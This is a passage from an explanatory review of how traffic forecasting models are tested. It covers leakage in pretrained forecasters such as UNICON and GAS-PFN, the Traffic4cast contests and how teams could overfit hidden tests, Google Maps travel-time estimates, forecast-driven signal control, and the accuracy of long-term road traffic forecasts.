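Wu and colleagues trained their model, UNICON, on 20 sources, including river flows, weather, power systems and two traffic datasets, PEMS04 and PEMS08. They tested it on a later part of PEMS04 and on two datasets left out of training, METR-LA and PEMS07. The traffic training data come from 2016 and early 2018, while the METR-LA and PEMS07 test periods are in 2012 and 2017, so the model could not have learned what happened on those test days from any traffic sensor in its training data.

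For each forecast, UNICON receives the last hour of traffic and five earlier examples from the same network, chosen because they resemble the current hour. The simplest baseline averages the outcomes of the same five examples, giving more weight to the closest matches. The stronger baselines were STAEformer on PEMS04 and PEMS07, and D²STGNN on METR-LA. Wu and colleagues trained both on the target roads and averaged three runs of each.

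UNICON clearly beat the simple average on all three traffic datasets but did not beat the locally trained networks. Most results improved when a language model designed ways to choose examples and combine or correct the forecasts, but even then UNICON beat the local models only on one river dataset and on Wikipedia page views. The main comparison scores the simple average as 0 and the local model as 1, so it shows how much of the gap UNICON closed but not its error in vehicles or miles per hour. The test did not include other pretrained forecasters, so it does not show whether UNICON is the best of them.

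### GAS-PFN

*GAS-PFN* keeps test data out of the model's parameters by using no real traffic readings in pretraining. Its designers generated a million artificial multi-sensor series from trends, weekly, monthly and annual cycles, and random noise. They spread each series over part of a real street network so that linked points influenced one another. The street maps came from 20 American metropolitan areas, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, but contained no traffic data.

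When forecasting, the model still receives local data for each sensor, consisting of the last 18 readings and 32 examples from the dataset's training period. The team compared it mainly with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2, Lag-Llama and TimePFN, an earlier model also pretrained on artificial data. They used the released versions of these models without training them on the target roads.

The table compares three of these pretrained models with two models trained on the target roads. The results for the latter two come from the studies described earlier. All figures are MAEs averaged over the first hour, and bold marks the best pretrained model.

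| Dataset | GAS-PFN | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | AR(12), trained locally | Graph WaveNet, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.83 | **4.38** | 4.73 | 4.10 | 3.03 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.21 | 2.24 | **2.18** | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| PEMS03 | **21.51** | 23.22 | 25.26 | 21.60 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | **27.16** | 31.26 | 31.77 | 27.79 | 18.80 |
| PEMS07 | **30.81** | 32.76 | 33.96 | 31.54 | 20.44 |
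| PEMS08 | **21.35** | 24.15 | 23.54 | 22.42 | 14.67 |

GAS-PFN won 27 of the 36 comparisons in its paper, which cover two error measures and three horizons. If any rival models had seen the test data, their errors would have been lower, so leakage cannot explain GAS-PFN's wins. But leakage could have helped Chronos-2 on METR-LA.

GAS-PFN's results are much less impressive when compared with those of local models. It is about as accurate as AR(12), a linear model of the last hour, on five datasets and clearly less accurate on METR-LA. Graph WaveNet's error is 28% to 37% lower than GAS-PFN's. On PEMS04, even Rodrigues's historical average does slightly better than GAS-PFN, with an MAE of 26.26. These figures come from different pipelines, but the gaps between GAS-PFN and Graph WaveNet are too large for that to matter much.

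The test also gave the general-purpose models unusually restricted input. Each received either 18 recent readings or those readings joined directly to a stretch from the end of the training period, with the days in between missing. The team reported whichever version had the lower test error at 90 minutes, which favours the general-purpose models. But in normal use, Chronos-2 could have received several unbroken weeks of readings. The results therefore apply to networks whose recent records have been interrupted, and are weak evidence of how the models compare when the sensors work normally.

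The GAS-PFN paper also compares the model with SCPT, which is trained on some of a network's roads and tested on the others. GAS-PFN had a lower one-hour MAE on all six datasets when SCPT trained on 10% of the roads, and on five when SCPT trained on 20% or 30%. SCPT generally improved as it trained on more roads. The comparison favours GAS-PFN in one respect, because that model received older examples from the test roads, while SCPT saw only their last hour.

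### Data recorded after training

Another solution is to test released models on readings recorded after the models were trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasters on seven groups of time series from 2026, none of them traffic data. Pretrained models did best in five groups. A simple statistical method ranked first for electricity, and no method was distinguishably better than the others for exchange rates.

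If the test period begins after a model's training data ends, the model can't have memorised the test days, but it may still have trained on the same type of data. TimesFM's developers say that Wikipedia page views made up most of its training data. On new page views, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on average than Chronos models, compared with 0.09 places on other data. Similarly, a model trained on five years of data from Californian freeways would still have an advantage there next year. A Californian road authority would benefit from that advantage, but it may not carry over to a city whose roads weren't in the training data.

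Researchers also cannot measure leakage by comparing a model's error on old and new data, because one period may be easier to forecast than the other. In the rain study, records from 2024 onwards were easier to forecast than those from 2010 to 2014, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the seen and unseen gauges. Researchers therefore have to compare all the models on the same new period.

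*TS-Arena* (2025) keeps test data out of pretraining by requiring forecasts before the true values exist, but its 186 series all concern energy. The same could be done for traffic, since California's archive keeps growing. Researchers could freeze the pretrained models, train local models on data up to the same date, and test them all on the following months. Including roads from a place absent from the pretraining data would also show how much the pretrained models depend on having seen data from the same place.

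## Contests with withheld data and forecasts in operation

In nearly all the tests described so far, the researchers who built a model also had the data on which they tested it. They could leave that data out of training, but nothing stopped them from looking at it. Contest organisers withhold the measured values from entrants, and in a working system those values don't exist until after the forecast is made.

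### The Traffic4cast contests

The Institute of Advanced Research in Artificial Intelligence in Vienna ran a contest called Traffic4cast every year from 2019 to 2022. In the first three years, the data were sequences of city maps. Each map showed five minutes of traffic, compiled from vehicles' GPS signals, and each pixel covered about 100 by 100 metres.

For the 2019 contest, the organisers released a year of traffic maps of Berlin, Istanbul and Moscow but left out certain days. Teams forecast the next 15 minutes on those days from the hour before, and uploaded the results to the organisers' servers for scoring (*Traffic4cast-Traffic Map Movie Forecasting*, 2019). *Traffic map prediction using UNet based deep convolutional neural network* (Choi, 2019) describes the winning entry, which used a U-Net, an image-processing network that shrinks a picture to capture its overall layout and then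 restores the detail. The 2020 contest extended the forecasts to an hour. Choi (2020), in *Utilizing UNet for the future traffic map prediction task*, combined several U-Nets by taking the average or median of their forecasts.

The withheld days of 2019 came from the same year as the training days, so the test did not show how well a model forecasts when conditions change. Lu, who won the main contest in 2021, criticizes both earlier contests for this in *Learning to Transfer for Traffic Forecasting via Multi-task Learning* (2021).

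The organisers made the 2021 contest harder, as Eichenberger, Neun and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic4cast at NeurIPS 2021*, explain. Every team received data from Moscow, Barcelona, Antwerp and Bangkok for both 2019 and 2020. The tests took place elsewhere:

| Contest | Test cities | Training data from those cities | Test periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Berlin, Istanbul, Melbourne, Chicago | 180 days from 2019 | 2020, during the pandemic |
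| Extended | Vienna, New York | None | Half from 2019, half from 2020 |

For each test period, teams saw one hour of maps, the time of day and the day of the week, but not the date. They had to forecast the maps 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes later. A map has 495 × 436 pixels, and each pixel holds a volume and a speed for each of four directions, so teams had to forecast about 10.4 million numbers per test period.

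The organisers ranked entries by mean squared error, which rewards forecasts of the mean. If a pixel on a quiet street records ten vehicles in one period out of five and none in the others, the best forecast by this measure is two vehicles, a number that never occurs. A team that tried to show where individual queues would form might therefore have lost. Eichenberger and colleagues found clear signs of averaging in the entries and compared it to the blurring reported in weather forecasts.

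The same two teams took first and second place in both contests. Lu won the core contest by averaging the predictions of nine U-Nets, each trained on all eight cities with training data. Choi won the extended contest by averaging those of four. This simple averaging slightly outperformed some methods designed to adapt a model to changed conditions.

The entries also differed greatly in size, so that result does not show that U-Nets are the best design. Lu's nine networks had 1.7 billion parameters in total, while the eighth-place entry had about one million. A contest ranks complete entries, including the computing power behind them. A re-run under one protocol is better for finding out which part of an entry made the difference.

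Most of the leading entries did not use the time of day or the day of the week, although these had greatly improved the simple linear models on Californian roads. Eichenberger and colleagues suggest that an hour of traffic data from a whole city, together with the road map, contains most of the useful information. The pandemic may also have made the usual daily and weekly patterns less reliable for forecasting. They caution that other approaches might still benefit from calendar data.

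In 2022 the organisers changed the task, and a different kind of model did well. Teams received only the previous hour's vehicle counts, in 15-minute totals, from scattered road detectors in London, Madrid and Melbourne. According to *Multi-task Learning for Sparse Traffic Forecasting* (2022), teams in the core contest had to forecast how congested every road segment would be 15 minutes later, and those in the extended contest had to forecast travel times.

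Lumiste and Ilie came second in the core contest with an ensemble of decision trees that took compressed detector counts as input (*Large scale traffic forecasting with gradient boosting*, 2022). Wu, Lyu and colleagues also used decision trees in the travel-time contest, where they came second and beat several graph neural networks (*Similarity-based Feature Extraction for Large-scale Sparse Traffic Forecasting*, 2022). The trees may have been competitive because, with so few detectors, a graph network has little information to pass between neighbouring roads.

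### How teams can overfit a hidden test

Withholding the answers does not fully protect them if teams can see their scores and try again. Let ē be the average of the true values minus a team's forecasts. If the team raises every forecast by c, its mean squared error changes by

c² − 2cē

Suppose that raising all forecasts by 1 lowers the mean squared error from 50 to 49.4. If ē is the average amount by which the original forecasts were too low, then −0.6 = 1 − 2ē, so ē is 0.8. Raising the original forecasts by 0.8 brings the error down to 49.36. The team has learned this without seeing any of the withheld data. By repeating the process for each city or hour of the day, it could correct many such biases, but the corrections might not suit any other month.

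Even without such tricks, a model can win by luck when there are many attempts, as on the public datasets. Traffic Technology Today (2021) reports that the 2020 contest received almost 600 submissions. Organisers can reduce the role of luck by limiting the number of uploads, or by basing the final ranking on a second set of withheld data, on which they score entries only once.

Teams can also learn from the test inputs. In 2021, several teams improved their scores by using a mask, a map of the pixels where traffic can occur, and forecasting zero everywhere else, though the two leading teams used no mask. *Solving Traffic4Cast Competition with U-Net and Temporal Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports that the third-placed team in the core contest improved its score further by adding pixels from the 2020 test inputs to its mask. Three of the eight entries that Eichenberger and colleagues describe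 used test inputs in this way. A mask built from all the test inputs uses data from hours later than the one being forecast, which a live system would not have, though the inputs did not contain the answers.

After a contest ends, researchers can use its data as an ordinary benchmark. *A Road-Conditioned Traffic Movie Prediction Network with Spatiotemporal and Structure-Consistent Learning* (2026) uses Traffic4cast maps of Berlin, Antwerp and Moscow but divides each city's files into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The researchers had the test answers, so the errors they report are weaker evidence than contest scores and are not comparable with them.

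### Travel times in Google Maps

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph neural network that Google put into service, and reports both an offline test and results from real trips. The network forecasts the travel time along a "supersegment", a chain of about 20 connected road segments. It makes separate forecasts for vehicles entering the chain now and in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes.

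To estimate how long a trip will take, the system goes through the supersegments in order. If the first should take ten minutes, it uses the ten-minute forecast for the second. When the arrival time falls between two forecast horizons, it interpolates between their forecasts.

The team compared the graph network with two simple methods and with DeepSets, a neural network that receives the same road segments but ignores how they connect. The first simple method adds up travel times at current speeds, much as persistence would. The second uses average speeds for that hour and weekday over the past 17 weeks. The offline test used later data than the training set and measured errors on single supersegments. The online test covered whole trips during one week in January 2021. These are the root mean squared errors in seconds, with the offline figures for vehicles entering the supersegment immediately:

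| Region | Offline: current speeds | DeepSets | Graph network | Online: current speeds | DeepSets | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 42.31 | 37.33 | **36.84** | 130.05 | 119.76 | **118.63** |
| Los Angeles | 47.58 | 40.71 | **40.32** | 154.19 | 139.02 | **138.10** |
| Tokyo | 63.56 | 52.15 | **51.64** | 211.85 | 182.73 | **181.98** |
| Singapore | 45.09 | 37.56 | **36.79** | 127.54 | 109.39 | **108.78** |

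The ranking was the same in both tests, which is good evidence that the offline test identified a better model. The margins were smaller online. The graph network's error was 13% to 19% lower offline than the error of estimates based on current speeds, and 9% to 15% lower online, on real trips. Its lead over DeepSets shrank from 1–2% to less than 1%. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues expected small gains on single supersegments to add up over a whole route, but in Singapore the lead fell from 0.77 seconds to 0.61.

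The online test also gave the two neural networks an advantage over the simple methods, because only the networks could fall back on other models for roads with missing data.

The paper's best-known result uses another measure. Google counts a "negative ETA outcome" when the error of an estimated time of arrival exceeds a threshold that the paper does not disclose. The graph network reduced these outcomes by more than 40% in Sydney compared with the previous system, which used linear regression on each road segment.

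A 40% reduction in the share of trips whose error exceeds a threshold can come from a much smaller reduction in the typical error. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and the threshold is 200 seconds. About 4.6% of trips exceed it. If the standard deviation falls by only 10%, to 90 seconds, the share drops to 2.6%, a reduction of 42%. The paper does not report the previous system's root mean squared error, so readers cannot tell how much the average error improved.

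Running a live service also affected which model Google chose. Adding nearby roads to each supersegment, along with markers for the main route, lowered the offline error by up to 0.29 seconds, but it took more storage and slowed computation. The team also worried that users would notice variation between saved versions of the same model, so they reduced this variation by averaging the model's parameters during training.

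These results show that the estimates became more accurate, but not that drivers arrived sooner. The test also leaves out people who saw a long estimate and stayed at home, because travel time can be measured only for trips that people made. To measure the benefit to drivers, an operator could randomly assign users to the old or the new estimates and compare their journeys.

### Forecasts that control traffic signals

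Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, measured both the accuracy of a forecasting model and the delays that resulted from using it. They simulated a grid of 16 intersections and a network of 21 intersections in the German city of Ingolstadt. The incidents were stopped vehicles that blocked one or more lanes.

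Every ten seconds, the GNN-MPC controller chooses which traffic lights turn green. It uses graph neural networks to forecast queues under different signal plans, and searches for the plan with the shortest predicted queues and, in Ingolstadt, waiting times. It then carries out the first step of that plan and plans again with new measurements.

The forecasts were good in normal traffic but poor where there was an incident. These are the mean absolute errors for queues in Ingolstadt, in vehicles per lane:

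| Traffic | Forecast horizon | Learned model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 seconds | **0.080** | 0.195 |
| Normal | 60 seconds | **0.168** | 0.198 |
| Affected by an incident | 10 seconds | 0.684 | **0.077** |
| Affected by an incident | 60 seconds | 1.439 | **0.242** |

On lanes affected by an incident, the learned model's error was almost nine times that of persistence, which assumes no change, when forecasting ten seconds ahead, and about six times when forecasting a minute ahead. Persistence works well in this case because a blocked queue changes little in ten seconds.

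GNN-MPC, the controller that used this model, nevertheless produced the shortest travel times. Nguyen and colleagues ran five incident scenarios in Ingolstadt five times each. They compared GNN-MPC with fixed signal timings, five controllers trained by trial and error, and MaxPressure, a rule that gives priority to movements with long queues behind the light and short queues ahead. They measured travel time from each vehicle's scheduled departure, so it includes time spent waiting to enter a full network.

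| Controller | Average travel time | Trips completed, of 4,240 | Vehicles that never entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 332.8 s | 3,808 | 27 |
| MaxPressure | 309.5 s | 3,753 | 193 |
| Best of the five trained controllers, by travel time | 307.9 s | 3,802 | 20 |
| MaxPressure with upstream queues | 268.2 s | 3,840 | 15 |
| GNN-MPC | **232.8 s** | **3,958** | **12** |

Part of GNN-MPC's advantage comes from better measurements. Many lanes at the stop lines in Ingolstadt are very short, so queues extend beyond them. GNN-MPC receives counts of the vehicles queued beyond these lanes. Giving MaxPressure the same counts more than halved the gap, but GNN-MPC's travel time was still 13% lower.

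A more accurate forecast does not always lead to better signal control, because choosing a plan requires predicting how each option would change the queues. Persistence predicts the same queues whichever light turns green, so every plan would look equally good. However, if a model overestimates a blocked queue by two vehicles under every plan, the error does not affect which plan looks best.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the learned model by replacing it with a conventional queue model and leaving the planning method unchanged. The conventional model adds arriving vehicles to each queue and subtracts those that can leave on green. In Ingolstadt, its queue error at 60 seconds was only 21% higher than the learned model's (0.206 against 0.170), but travel time rose by 72.6 seconds, or 31%. On the grid, its error at ten seconds was more than twice as high (0.059 against 0.027), but travel time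 rose by only 3.3 seconds. The change in forecast error was therefore a poor predictor of the change in travel time.

Another test was closer to the controller's task. The team took 150 moments from the Ingolstadt runs, simulated every possible choice of green light at one intersection, and checked whether each model had picked the best one. At intersections with mostly short lanes and upstream counts, the learned model was right in 74% of 93 cases and the conventional one in 60%. Over all 150 cases, the difference was too uncertain to interpret. The team concluded that these tests are consistent with the better control but do not fully explain it.

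The benefit for vehicles close to an incident is less certain in Ingolstadt. Among vehicles whose planned routes passed an incident, average travel time was 66 seconds lower with GNN-MPC than with MaxPressure, but the 95% interval, which allows for the small number of scenarios, runs from 208 seconds lower to 76 seconds higher. In the simulation, GNN-MPC also received information about each incident immediately, and the time needed to compute a plan, which is close to the ten seconds available, was ignored. A trial on real streets would have to deal with delays in both learning of incidents and computing plans.

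### Planned roads and the traffic that came

Planners also forecast traffic years ahead to decide whether to build or widen a road. These forecasts use different models from those that predict traffic in the next hour, and are usually for an average day. Once the road opens, anyone can compare the forecast with a traffic count.

The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), also known as NCHRP Report 934, set out to measure and improve the accuracy of such forecasts. The researchers compared forecasts with counts for 1,291 road projects in six American states and four European countries. They calculated

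percentage difference = 100% × (count − forecast) ÷ forecast

Unlike MAPE, the formula divides by the forecast, because planners know the forecast but not yet the count when they make a decision.

| Result for 1,291 projects | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|
| Average | −5.6% |
| Average size, ignoring direction | 17.3% |
| Middle 90% of projects | −37.6% to +36.9% |

Counts were below the forecast for about two thirds of the projects. For a road with a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, the average result would be a count of about 18,900, and the middle 90% of results would range from about 12,500 to 27,400. The small average difference is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any one forecast. The National Academies also found that forecasts were more accurate for freeways than for smaller roads, even after allowing for traffic volume.

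The recession that began in 2007 explains much of the average shortfall. The researchers estimated that traffic falls by 3% for each percentage point of extra unemployment. When they adjusted the counts for this, the average changed from 5.6% below the forecast to 1.3% above it. The spread remained wide, so the recession was not the main reason individual forecasts missed.

Most of the errors would not have changed the number of lanes. The researchers calculated how many lanes each of 3,912 road segments needed for the forecast traffic and for the actual traffic. Only 36 segments needed an extra lane for the actual traffic, and 158 needed fewer. An error of 17% may be harmless when choosing between two lanes and three, but it could matter more for a toll road whose revenue has to repay loans.

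The 1,291 projects are not a random sample of all forecasts, and this could affect their results for several reasons. One is that agencies may be more likely to build roads with high forecasts. Suppose every proposed road would carry 20,000 vehicles a day, but half are forecast to carry 16,000 and half 24,000. If an agency builds only the roads with the higher forecast, every count will be 17% below its forecast, even though the forecasts for all the proposed roads were right on average. This effect is probably weaker for resurfacing, which roads need whether or not traffic grows.

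Record-keeping also affected the sample. Many agencies had not kept their old forecasts, and those that survived from earlier decades were often for major projects. One agency had recorded nearly all its forecasts since the early 2000s and supplied 44% of the sample. The average absolute difference between its forecasts and the traffic counts was 13.7%, compared with 20.1% for the other agencies, perhaps because its records included more routine work. The sample also excluded projects without a usable count after opening.

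The case for a new road depends on how traffic with the road would differ from traffic without it. After the road opens, only traffic with the road can be counted, so even a complete archive would leave the forecast of traffic without it unchecked.
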